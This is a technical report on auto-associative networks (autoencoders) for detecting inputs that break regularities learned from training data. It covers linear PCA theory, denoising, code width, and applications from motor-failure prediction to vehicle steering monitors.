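# Auto-associative networks for detecting broken assumptions in learned representations

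## What an auto-associative network is and what counts as a broken assumption

An auto-associative network, now usually called an autoencoder, is a neural network that learns to output a copy of its own input. It learns from a limited set of examples, under a constraint that keeps it from copying everything, so it usually copies inputs like those examples well and many other inputs badly. Engineers treat a poor copy as a warning, because it suggests that the input lacks some regularity that all the examples shared. Another model trained on the same examples may be relying on that regularity.

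A classifier trained only on pictures of kittens and puppies will label a picture of a kumquat "kitten" or "puppy", because it has no third output. Bui and Marks give this example in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*. They consider adding a third class for everything else but find it impractical, because the set of pictures that show neither a kitten nor a puppy is far too large to collect. They propose instead a second network, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct pictures of kittens and puppies, which screens each picture before the classifier receives it. The autoencoder should reconstruct the kumquat poorly, and a picture is rejected when it differs greatly from its reconstruction.

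Their experiment used simpler pictures. Bui and Marks trained the autoencoder on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, then tested it on 10,000 new digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing in the same format. The error averaged about 2.4 for the digits and 7.9 for the clothing, on a scale from 0 for a perfect copy to 28 for the worst possible one. The new digits are *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data, and the clothing is *out-of-distribution*. Digits and clothing are easy to tell apart, so the result shows little more than that the method can work.

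Bui and Marks also point out that a good copy proves little, because a picture of something else may lie close to what the autoencoder has learned. They hold that a picture far from what it has learned is not a kitten or a puppy. That seems too strong, because the autoencoder could also make a bad copy of a kitten in odd lighting.

### The parts of the network

An input is a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, such as the brightness of each pixel. In the notation of Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, the first half of the network, the *encoder* $g$, turns the input into another list, usually a much shorter one, $h = g(x)$. This is the *code*. The second half, the *decoder* $f$, turns the code back into $n$ numbers, the *reconstruction* $\hat{x} = f(h)$. Subtracting the reconstruction from the input gives the *residual*, $x - \hat{x}$, which is still a list of $n$ numbers and so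 shows where the copy went wrong. The *reconstruction error* boils the residual down to one number, most often its mean squared value:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that $e$ is small on average over the training examples. It needs no labels because the correct output for each input is the input itself.

Without a constraint, this procedure can produce a network that only copies its input. If the middle layer is as wide as the input, the encoder can pass every number through unchanged and the decoder can write it out again. The error is then zero for every input, whether or not it resembles the training data, so the network can't detect anything. Michelucci gives two remedies. One is a *bottleneck*, a middle layer with fewer units than the input has numbers. The other is regularisation, a penalty during training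 that discourages the network from using its full capacity. A *sparse autoencoder* has a constraint of this second kind. Its middle layer is wide, often wider than the input, but only a few of the units may be active for any one input.

The width of a bottleneck is a compromise. Michelucci trained autoencoders on the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each. With 8 units in the bottleneck, a 4 came back as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3. With 16 units the reconstructions were imperfect but mostly legible, and with 64 they were much better. A detector with an 8-unit bottleneck would flag ordinary digits, while one with too wide a bottleneck would tend to copy any input.

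### Broken assumptions

A *broken assumption* here is a regularity that held throughout the training data but does not hold for the current input.

Suppose that two thermometers sit on the same pipe and agreed in every training example. An autoencoder whose code is a single number can reach a low error only by storing the common temperature and outputting it twice. If one thermometer then reads 20 degrees and the other 30, the closest reconstruction the network can produce is a pair of equal numbers, 25 and 25. This leaves residuals of −5 and 5 and a mean squared error of 25. Each reading may be normal on its own, so a range check on each thermometer would pass both, even though the relation between them has broken.

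A second case is a hospital that replaces its scanner. The new images show the same organs but have a different texture. This change in how inputs look is a *covariate shift*. The kumquat is a *semantic shift*, a change in what the inputs show, because it belongs to an unknown class. An autoencoder alone cannot tell the two shifts apart, because an unfamiliar texture can increase its residual just as an unfamiliar object can.

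These assumptions need not appear in any specification. The network learns whatever statistical regularities help it copy its input, including ones the engineers may never have thought about, such as image texture. If all the kittens in the training set were photographed indoors, a kitten on a lawn may raise an unwanted alarm. The network also cannot check an assumption that the training data never exhibited. If one of the two thermometers had been faulty during half of the training period, the data would not have shown that their readings agree, so a later disagreement would not violate anything the network had learned. Nor can the network check assumptions about things outside its input. If the doctors change their criterion for calling a scan abnormal, the scans look the same as before, so an autoencoder that receives only scans cannot detect the change.

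The *monitored model* is the network that does the task of interest, such as the classifier of kittens and puppies. The autoencoder is a separate network that acts as a detector, checking the monitored model's inputs or internal activations. TU Delft's *One-class Classification* makes the same distinction, using fruit as its example. A classifier that separates apples from pears quite well will still label a stray object a pear. Rejecting that object requires a separate one-class classifier, a model that describes one class of objects and distinguishes it from everything else. Either network can fail without the other, so the monitored model can be right about an input that the detector rejects or wrong about one that it passes.

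### Embeddings and the measures of a detector

The main alternative to autoencoders works on embeddings. An *embedding* is the vector of activations that a trained model computes for an input at a chosen layer. Inputs that the model treats alike tend to have embeddings that are close together, so the distance between two embeddings can serve as a rough measure of how differently the model treats the two inputs.

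An *embedding-distance detector* scores an input by how far its embedding lies from the embeddings of the training data. It often uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from a mean after dividing the deviation in each direction by the data's standard deviation in that direction. A deviation of 2 counts as 2 where the standard deviation is 1, and as 0.2 where it is 10.

Comparisons of detectors often report two figures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three normal inputs have reconstruction errors of 1, 2 and 4, and three out-of-distribution inputs have errors of 3, 5 and 6. There are nine pairs of one normal and one out-of-distribution input. The out-of-distribution input has the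 larger error in eight of them (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has to run at one. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. Suppose "positive" means out-of-distribution, and the threshold that catches 95 of 100 out-of-distribution inputs also flags 20 of 100 normal ones. Then FPR95 is 20%. Papers differ on which class is positive. Bui and Marks, for instance, count an accepted digit as a true positive. Under that convention, FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones, which might be 30% for the same detector. AUROC is the same under either convention, but an FPR95 figure means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

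### From auto-association to novelty detection

The term "auto-associative" predates its use for the networks in this report, and it also describes memories, such as the Hopfield network of 1982, that restore a stored pattern from a fragment. The networks in this report grew out of efforts to find a compact internal representation of a set of inputs, which researchers in the 1980s called the encoder problem. In *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images*, Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987) credit Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) with the first learning algorithm to solve this problem. Michelucci dates the autoencoder itself to a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams.

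Auto-associative networks have had several names. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, wrote of a multilayer perceptron (a network of several layers, each feeding the next) working in "auto-association mode", and related what it learns to principal component analysis, an older linear method. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, list "auto-encoding" and "identity mapping" as synonyms and describe the idea as a simple trick for doing without a teacher. Bourlard and Kabil (2022), in *Autoencoders reloaded*, treat "autoencoder" as the current name for the auto-associative multilayer perceptron. They call an autoencoder *undercomplete* if its code is smaller than the input and *overcomplete* if its code is as large or larger.

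The papers from the late 1980s used auto-associative networks for compression, not for detecting broken assumptions. Cottrell and colleagues cut one digitised photograph of their research group into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and trained a network to pass each patch, 64 numbers, through 16 hidden units. The network reproduced the photograph with little loss, except that the stripes on one man's shirt disappeared. With 32 hidden units, the stripes came back. Cottrell and colleagues had at first hoped for a network that would work on every image, but came to see this hope as somewhat misplaced, because the network learns the statistics of the image it trains on and other images have different statistics. This dependence on the training image is a drawback for compression, but a detector relies on it.

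Yet the same network did rather well on two new photographs, one of another group of people and one of a Cadillac. The errors were 1.27% and 0.76% of the image's squared intensity, against 0.47% for the training photograph (at a slightly coarser rounding of the code). Cottrell and colleagues expected it to do badly on images of text but had not tested this. So in 1987 an autoencoder could already copy a subject that was absent from its training data, as long as the small patches resembled those it was trained on.

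Auto-associative networks began to be used for detection in the 1990s. Dean Pomerleau used reconstruction to judge when a network that steered a vehicle was reliable. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck used it for classification in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (1995). They trained their system, Hippo, only on positive instances, expecting it to reconstruct positive instances accurately and negative ones inaccurately. At about the same time, a group at Siemens was trying to predict the breakdown of electric motors. *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction* (Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues, 1995) describes how the group tried an ordinary classifier before turning to an auto-associative network.

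A motor vibrates differently when it is about to fail mechanically, and an expert can hear the difference. Siemens wanted a cheap monitor that needed neither an expert nor vibration sensors. The monitor would measure the current on one phase of the power supply, because vibration shifts the rotor slightly, which changes the air gap around it and therefore the current. The classifier learned from current spectra of a single motor in four conditions (healthy, unbalanced, with a broken rotor bar, with a hole in a bearing race), each under ten loads. On new spectra from that motor, its accuracy was between 92% and 100%, depending on which frequencies it received. On a second motor that was not in its training data, the reported accuracies were between 25% and 55%, and the best of these required frequencies that Petsche and colleagues had picked using motor physics. This made the classifier unsuitable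 for the product, because the monitor is installed before the motor fails, when there are no labelled failures of that motor to learn from.

Petsche and colleagues therefore trained a separate autoencoder for each motor on spectra of that motor in good health, instead of trying to learn what faults look like. The network had 319 or 320 inputs, one per frequency, and 20 hidden units, and its score was the squared reconstruction error. In the laboratory, the error was small for healthy spectra and larger for faulty ones, although the errors for single spectra overlapped somewhat. Averaging eleven consecutive spectra before feeding them to the network separated the two groups much better. They chose the number of hidden units on the first motor and did not retune it for the other two, which counts in the method's favor. But they tested those two motors with only one fault, an imbalance, so the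 evidence that the method catches different kinds of faults comes from a single motor.

The field prototype was designed to be slow to raise an alarm, reporting a motor as bad only if more than five of the last ten averaged spectra had an error more than five standard deviations above the training mean. Petsche and colleagues installed it at an oil refinery, in a testing laboratory and on the ventilation system of an office building. They also tried an autoencoder on helicopter gearboxes for the US Navy, using 64 vibration features from each of eight sensors. In a blind test, it distinguished a damaged gearbox from normal ones in flight.

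By the time Petsche and colleagues published, only one failure had occurred on the monitored equipment, and the installed monitors detected it. When a filter on the inlet of a water circulation pump clogged, the daily average of the error rose from less than one standard deviation above the training mean to more than twenty. One event cannot establish a detection rate, but this one is informative because a clogged filter was not among the faults staged in the laboratory and, strictly speaking, is not a motor fault.

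## How learning to reconstruct encodes regularities in the data

The Siemens networks learned what a healthy spectrum looks like only by reducing their error on healthy examples. With encoder $g$ and decoder $f$, training looks for the pair that achieves

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\lVert x - f(g(x))\rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the distribution of normal inputs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it (in practice, over a finite training set). The expression inside the average is the squared length of the residual. This is $n$ times the mean squared error, so minimising one minimises the other.

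Inputs that $p$ never produces don't enter this average, so the objective doesn't require the network to copy them badly. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) contrasts this with a probabilistic model, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the training data lowers it elsewhere. Lowering an autoencoder's error on the training data doesn't have to raise its error elsewhere. If it copies an abnormal input badly, this is a side effect of the constraint on the network, which is easiest to follow when the network is linear.

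### The linear case

Suppose the encoder and the decoder each only multiply by a matrix. The encoder produces a code of $d$ numbers, $h = W_1x$, and the decoder produces a reconstruction of $n$ numbers, $\hat{x} = W_2h$. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, prove that adding constant offsets to such a network has the same effect as first subtracting the mean from the data, so we can assume the data have mean zero.

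The reconstruction $W_2h$ is always a weighted sum of the $d$ columns of $W_2$, so all reconstructions lie in one linear subspace through the origin, a line if $d = 1$ and a plane if $d = 2$. Training determines which subspace this is and where in it each input lands.

The network should map each input to the nearest point of the subspace, its orthogonal projection. For a fixed decoder $W_2$, Baldi and Hornik do this with the encoder $W_1 = (W_2^{\top}W_2)^{-1}W_2^{\top}$.

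The choice of subspace then follows from Pythagoras. The squared length of an input equals the squared length of its projection plus the squared length of its residual. The data fix the total, so the smallest average residual goes with the largest average projection, and the best subspace contains the directions in which the data vary most. These are the first $d$ principal components. Formally, they are the eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_d$ of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues, where the eigenvalue $v_i$ is the variance of the data along $u_i$. The residual is whatever lies in the other directions:

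$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i=d+1}^{n}(u_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

Its average squared length over the training data is the sum of the discarded variances, $v_{d+1} + \dots + v_n$.

A direction $u_i$ with very little variance gives an equation, $u_i\cdot x \approx 0$, that holds throughout the training data. The network can drop that direction because assuming a value of zero there adds almost no reconstruction error on the training examples. A linear autoencoder thus encodes $n-d$ equations, and its residual shows how far an input violates each of them. With 784 pixels and a code of 16 units, it encodes 768 equations. Some may describe the data poorly, since a direction outside the top 16 can still have a fair amount of variance.

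Bourlard and Kamp derived this optimum from the singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the best approximation to a matrix by a simpler one. Baldi and Hornik added that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, where the error still decreases in some direction, so there are no poor local minima to trap gradient descent.

However, individual hidden units need not correspond to principal components. Multiplying $W_1$ by any invertible $d \times d$ matrix and $W_2$ by its inverse leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Baldi and Hornik therefore expected trained weights to look rather random, and thought this apparent randomness had hidden the link to principal components in earlier simulations. The residual also stays the same, but distances between codes can change.

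Engineers often add a penalty $\alpha(\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2)$ to keep the weights small. Kunin and colleagues show that the network then still finds the principal directions but shrinks what it copies along them. If we average the error over the training set, the network multiplies a component with variance $v$ along one of these directions by $1 - \alpha/v$ when $v$ exceeds $\alpha$, and removes it otherwise. As a result, normal inputs have a small residual even inside the subspace.

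Another common change is to tie the weights, forcing the decoder to be the transpose of the encoder. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that a tied network can end training away from the principal components if its random initial weights are large and the data do not vary at all in some directions. This can happen even with one hidden unit. If its weight vector $w$ lies entirely in directions where the data never vary, then $w\cdot x = 0$ for every training input, and every reconstruction is zero. Turning $w$ slightly towards the data would reproduce a little of the input, but because the decoder uses the same $w$, it would also add to the output a component in a direction where the data never vary. When $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is greater than 2, this adds more error than it removes, so $w$ stays where it is. An engineer can catch this by comparing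 the trained network's error with the sum of the discarded variances.

### Two sensors that should agree

We return to the two thermometers on one pipe and measure each reading as a deviation from that thermometer's average. Suppose the code has one unit and the training data have variance 4 (standard deviation 2) along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction in which the readings rise and fall together, and variance 0.04 (standard deviation 0.2) along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction in which they disagree.

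The best linear autoencoder keeps the common direction, so it still replaces each reading with the average of the two. The average squared residual on the training data is 0.04.

Point A, at $(1,1)$, has code 1 and reconstruction $(1,1)$, so its residual is zero. Point B, at $(2,0)$, has the same code and reconstruction, so its residual is $(1,-1)$. The squared length of this residual is 2, fifty times the training average. The residual has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and lies entirely in the direction where the sensors should agree. The standard deviation in that direction is 0.2, so B is about 7 standard deviations out.

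B breaks the assumption that $x_1 - x_2 \approx 0$. A range check would again miss this. Each reading has a variance of 2.02, so a reading of 2 is only 1.4 standard deviations from average, and the other reading is exactly average. The common temperature is unremarkable too, since it is the same as A's. The residual doesn't show which thermometer is faulty, because B could result from either the first sensor reading too high or the second reading too low.

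If training had kept the disagreement direction instead, the network would have been at the saddle point that Baldi and Hornik analyzed. The average squared residual would be 4 instead of 0.04, and A and B would both score 2.

The residual in this example depends only on how closely the sensors agree, so $(100,100)$ also scores zero. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that linear autoencoders in general have this weakness.

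### Curved surfaces

Many regularities are nonlinear. Suppose $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1^2$. Their correlation is zero, because the left half of the parabola cancels the right half. A linear autoencoder with one code unit keeps $x_1$ and replaces $x_2$ with its mean, 1/3. The normal point $(1,1)$ then has a squared residual of 0.44, while $(0,1/3)$, which lies off the parabola, has a residual of zero. A detector of broken assumptions based on this residual would therefore rank the normal point as more anomalous than the point that breaks the pattern.

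Adding a non-linear function to the hidden units does not fix this by itself. Bourlard and Kamp called such functions useless for auto-association. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, every reconstruction is still a weighted sum of $d$ fixed columns, so the reconstructions lie in a flat subspace and cannot be more accurate than those from the best such subspace. Japkowicz, Hanson and Gluck (2000) object in *Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA* that non-linear hidden units do let an autoencoder perform non-linear classification.

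Both can be right, because Bourlard and Kamp's result concerns the lowest error a network can reach on its training data, and two networks with the same training error can treat new inputs differently. For instance, hidden units whose output levels off for large inputs limit how far out a reconstruction can lie, whereas a linear network has no such limit. Detectors are used on new inputs, so this difference matters more for detection than for compression.

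The encoder and decoder each need their own hidden layer to follow a curve. Kramer's *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks* used auto-associative networks of this kind to uncover both linear and non-linear correlations. Malthouse's *Limitations of Nonlinear PCA as performed with Generic Neural Networks* interprets Kramer's five-layer network geometrically. The decoder half defines a curve or surface through the training data, and the encoder half gives each input a position on it. For the parabola, the encoder could output $h = x_1$ and the decoder $(h, h^2)$. Every normal point would then have a residual of zero, and $(0,1/3)$ would be reconstructed as $(0,0)$, with a squared residual of 0.11.

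Malthouse shows that the reconstruction is not always the nearest point on the curve, because the encoder is continuous. For example, $(0,1)$ lies between the two arms of the parabola. Its nearest points are about $(-0.71, 0.5)$ on the left arm and $(0.71, 0.5)$ on the right, both at a squared distance of 0.75. As an input moves from left to right through $(0,1)$, its nearest point jumps from one arm to the other. A continuous encoder cannot jump, so its output has to sweep through the bottom of the parabola. The network with $h = x_1$ returns $(0,0)$ for this input, with a squared residual of 1. This is mostly harmless for a detector, since it exaggerates the error on an input that is abnormal anyway.

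The network also needs enough flexibility to follow curves in the data. One of Bouman and Heskes's test datasets is a noisy parabola of 100 points. They tried a network with layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, then one with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units to model the curve better. Both networks had a one-unit code because a parabola is one-dimensional, however sharply it bends.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, describe the same behaviour locally. Regularisation pushes the output towards a constant, while the reconstruction error forces the network to distinguish neighbouring training examples. As a result, the output changes as the input moves along the surface where the data lie, but changes little as the input moves away from it. Principal component analysis preserves the same directions everywhere, whereas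 a non-linear autoencoder can preserve different directions at different points.

### Denoising and the slope of the density

A *denoising autoencoder* receives a corrupted input and learns to output the clean one. Suppose the corruption adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to each number in the input. Alain and Bengio related the residual of such a network to the probability density $p(x)$, which is high where training data are common and low where they are rare.

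A noisy point $x$ may have come from any clean point $x - \varepsilon$ nearby. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of these candidates, each weighted by its density:

$$r(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[\,p(x-\varepsilon)\,(x-\varepsilon)\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[\,p(x-\varepsilon)\,]}$$

When the noise is small, only close neighbours count, and $p(x-\varepsilon)$ is approximately $p(x) - \varepsilon\cdot\nabla p(x)$. Putting this into the formula turns the numerator into $x\,p(x) + \sigma^2\nabla p(x)$ and the denominator into $p(x)$. Dividing, and using the fact that $\nabla p/p$ is the gradient of $\log p$, gives

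$$r(x) - x \approx \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(x)$$

The reconstruction moves a noisy input towards denser data, because the input is more likely to have come from the side where clean points are more common. In 2011, Vincent found a similar link between reconstruction and data density, which *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) credits as the first formal probabilistic interpretation of regularised autoencoders. Vincent's result required a network of a particular form, and Alain and Bengio later removed that requirement.

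Their theorem holds for a network with unlimited capacity and data, as the noise shrinks to zero. They checked it on a known one-dimensional density, using 1,000 freely adjustable values in place of a neural network. The estimated slope approached the true one as $\sigma$ fell from 1.00 to 0.06.

In the two-sensor example, assume Gaussian data and a noise variance of 0.001. An ideal denoising autoencoder then moves B about 0.035 towards the line where the sensors agree, and only about 0.00035 along that line towards the average. It moves A about 0.00035. Both residuals are small because the noise variance multiplies them, but B's is about a hundred times as long as A's. The network corrects each deviation in proportion to its size divided by the variance in that direction, so it corrects a disagreement between the sensors much more strongly than an equal change in their common temperature.

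The residual of a denoising autoencoder measures how steeply the log density changes at an input, not how rare the input is, and this slope can be zero where data are rare. Suppose a sensor's readings form two equal clusters centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 4 is ordinary, since about a third of each cluster lies at least that far from its centre. The slope of the log density there is about −1, so the residual has a size of about $\sigma^2$. A reading of 0 is 27 times less likely, but its residual is zero because it lies exactly halfway between the clusters, where their slopes cancel. A threshold on the residual would therefore flag the ordinary reading before the rare one.

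Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder on points along a spiral in the plane and drew an arrow from each location to its reconstruction. The arrows shrank almost to nothing on the arms of the spiral, as expected, but also halfway between neighbouring arms, where there were no data. They chose two of the most visually appealing results from several training runs, so this illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how often it happens. The effect has a general cause, however. Between two dense regions, the arrows must switch from pointing at one to pointing at the other, and if they change continuously, there is a place where they point at neither.

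This contradicted Ranzato and colleagues (2008), who had treated reconstruction error as an energy, low where the density is high and high where it is low. Alain and Bengio found that the error reflects the slope of the energy. They believe this holds for regularised autoencoders in general, but they prove it only for the denoising network and a closely related one, and offer an intuition for the rest. A bottleneck without noise doesn't measure density either. In the linear case, its residual gives the distance to the learned subspace, so A would score zero even if readings of $(1,1)$ were rare.

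### The width of the code

The width of the code determines which variations count as normal and which count as violations. If we add a pressure gauge to the two thermometers, and its reading varies independently with variance 1, the variances are 4 for the common temperature, 1 for the pressure and 0.04 for the disagreement between the thermometers. B becomes $(2,0,0)$, with the same disagreement as before and an average pressure.

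| Code units | Average squared residual on normal inputs | Squared residual of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With one unit, the code cannot represent the pressure, so every ordinary change in pressure adds to the error. About 16% of normal inputs would score higher than B. The network has in effect encoded the false equation "pressure is constant" alongside the true one about the thermometers, and the error score combines violations of both. The 8-unit network that redrew a 4 as a 9 had the same problem with handwritten digits.

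With two units, the residual contains only the disagreement, so B stands out clearly. Adding a third unit lets the code represent the disagreement too, and the network then reconstructs B perfectly, along with every other input.

Training error doesn't help in choosing the width, because it falls with each added unit and reaches zero exactly when the detector stops working. In this example, the large gap between the variances of 1 and 0.04 suggests a width. When the variances decrease gradually, someone has to decide how much variation still counts as normal, or test several widths on examples of the faults that matter.

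In a non-linear network, the width of the code limits the dimension of the learned surface but not its shape. With a single code unit, for example, the reconstructions of two-number inputs lie along a curve. A flexible enough decoder could wind that curve back and forth until it passed close to every point in a square, and a matching encoder could then give almost every input in the square a small residual. A narrow code may therefore not prevent the network from copying its inputs if the rest of the network is very flexible.

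Nor does a wide code always lead to copying. In the spiral experiment, Alain and Bengio used 1,000 hidden units for inputs of only two numbers. The network did not simply return its input, because copying a noisy point also copies the noise. They show that training with a little noise is nearly the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert r(x)-x\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\left\lVert\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\right\rVert^2\right]$$

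The second term penalises the output for changing when the input changes. Letting the output follow the input along the arms of the spiral reduces the error on the training data by more than the penalty it adds. Letting it follow the input away from the arms reduces the error little, since the clean training points all lie on the arms. The noise level thus restricts the network partly as the width of a bottleneck does. Alain and Bengio warn that if $\sigma$ is too large, the network learns a blurred version of the density. If it is too small, training never reaches points far from the data, and the network can behave strangely there.

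## Where the network is attached: inputs, hidden layers or frozen features

An autoencoder can learn to copy any list of numbers, so an engineer has to decide which list to give it. A steering network, for example, turns a camera image into several layers of activations and then into a steering angle. An autoencoder could copy the image without using the steering network. A decoder could reconstruct the image from one of the steering network's hidden layers. Or an autoencoder could copy that hidden layer's activations instead of the image. These detectors learn different regularities, so they can disagree about the same input.

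### A separate autoencoder on the inputs

Bui and Marks's screen for kittens and puppies, which is of the simplest kind, works on the raw inputs and shares no weights with the monitored model, so nobody has to inspect that model's internals or retrain it. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, count this independence as a practical advantage because a separate safety team can build the monitor after the model is finished.

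Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, put such a monitor on a robot that navigates by camera. A neural network predicts collisions from the image, which lets the robot drive fast where the way ahead looks clear. An autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training images. If the autoencoder's mean squared error is too high, the robot ignores the prediction and returns to a preset safe behaviour. In familiar kinds of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than under the safe behaviour alone.

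The fallback also lets the robot gather its own training data. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, describes a robot that starts with no training, so every place is novel to it. It drives cautiously, labels the images it collects, and learns from them, gradually widening the range of places where it can trust its predictions. A false alarm only slows the robot somewhat, whereas failing to detect a novel place could cause a collision.

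Richter and Roy cautioned that their test environment was highly structured and did not represent real driving. Chen, Yoon and Shao, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, think the autoencoder did well because this structure let it more or less memorise the training images.

Richter and Roy also tested their detector on handwritten digits, with letters as the novel images. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, repeated this test and then made it harder. Their autoencoder had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 50 units each and 784 outputs. It classified an image as novel if the reconstruction error exceeded the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images. It accepted all 100 test digits and flagged all 100 letters.

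For the harder test, Rausch and colleagues removed every 2, 3 and 5 from the training data and presented those digits as novel. The autoencoder missed 83% of them. This is not surprising, since a 2 consists of curves and strokes that also occur in other digits, and a code of 50 units can represent them in a new combination. An ordinary classifier had the opposite weakness. Set to call an image novel when no class reached a probability of 99%, it missed 14 of 100 unknown digits but 69 of 100 letters.

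They then redesigned the autoencoder around the classifier's task. For $n$ known classes, their rule sets the size of the middle layer between $\log_2 n$ (rounded up) and $n$ units. The lower limit is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to tell $n$ classes apart. Seven known digits therefore allow three to seven units. Their best network had hidden layers of 512, 128, 7, 128 and 512 units, and missed 8% of the unknown digits while flagging 8% of the known ones.

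In the final version of their detector, Rausch and colleagues compared labels instead of pixels. The monitored classifier labels both the image and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the detector flags the image as novel if the two labels differ. An autoencoder that has never been trained on a 2 may reconstruct it as something closer to a 7, which changes the classifier's label. This version flagged all 100 unknown digits and all 100 letters, but also 20 of 100 known digits.

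These figures are encouraging but come from a small test. Rausch and colleagues chose the layer sizes by experimenting on this same task, which may make the result look better than it is, and they warn that it does not generalise to other data. Zero misses in 100 trials is also compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. Comparing labels can also miss errors. If the classifier mistakes a 2 for a 7 and the autoencoder redraws it as a 7, the labels agree and the image passes.

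### When the two networks learn different features

The main objection to a separate autoencoder, raised by Ferreira and colleagues in their survey, is that two networks trained on the same data may not learn the same features. The autoencoder may generalise to an unfamiliar input on which the monitored model fails, and so raise no alarm.

The 83% of unknown digits that went undetected illustrate this. Both networks had learned from the same seven digits, which did not include 2. The autoencoder could still copy a 2, because copying a new digit requires only familiar strokes. The classifier had no output for a 2, so any digit it named would be wrong.

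The mismatch can also cause false alarms. If an unfamiliar billboard appears beside the road, the autoencoder has to reproduce it and may do so badly, while the steering network may rely only on the road and still steer well. Chen and colleagues therefore describe monitors based on image similarity as sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic.

Their clearest example of a trusting monitor's problem is an adversarial image, which is an image altered to make a model fail. Their method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would increase the steering network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. With a shift of 0.001, the predicted steering angle went from 0 to 26 degrees, although the image looked unchanged. The shifts are tailored to the steering network's weights. An autoencoder has different weights, so there is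 no particular reason to expect its error to rise much.

Chen and colleagues therefore gave their detector information from the steering network. It receives ten activations from near the steering output and a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that contributed most to the steering angle. From these it learns to predict the size of the steering error. The detector is no longer an autoencoder and, unlike one, it needs the correct steering angles during training, and adversarial images as examples of large errors.

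How much the objection matters depends on the monitored model. Ferreira and colleagues consider input monitors effective when engineers can clearly define the intended operating conditions and the model makes almost no errors within them. The monitor then only has to detect when conditions have changed. If the model has weaknesses even under normal conditions, a detector that uses no information from the model is unlikely to find them.

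### Redrawing the input from the monitored model's hidden layer

Long before these driving monitors, Dean Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) added a decoder to a network that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers, and passed it through a much smaller hidden layer to 30 output units that indicated the steering direction. The decoder was a second array of 960 output units, connected to the same hidden layer and trained to reconstruct the image.

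A person drove the vehicle for about three minutes, over a quarter to half a mile of road, to collect several hundred training images, each paired with the person's steering direction. The network learned both tasks together by backpropagation, which adjusts weights to reduce the error at the output. As a result, the hidden units encoded features common in the training images, such as the position and orientation of the road edges and lane markers.

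On a road with a different number of lanes from the training roads, the steering network's hidden units cannot represent everything in the image. The decoder receives only their activations, so it reconstructs the image poorly. The steering output depends on the same activations, so Pomerleau reasoned that it would probably be wrong too. Sharing the hidden units is the advantage over a separate autoencoder, whose code could retain information that the steering network had lost.

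Pomerleau scored each reconstruction by its correlation with the image. If $I$ is the image and $R$ the reconstruction, the correlation is

$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

where a bar means the average over all pixels and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the pixels. The reconstruction error is $1-\rho$. It is zero for a perfect copy, but also for a copy that is uniformly too dark or has too little contrast. Pomerleau wanted this tolerance because overall brightness and contrast sometimes differed between image and reconstruction even on familiar roads.

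He tested the network on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a one-lane path, passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. The steering error was the difference in curvature between the turns the network and a person chose at the same point. It correlated with the reconstruction error at 0.92. The network steered and reconstructed accurately on a one-lane image that resembled the training data, but did both badly at a fork and on the two-lane street.

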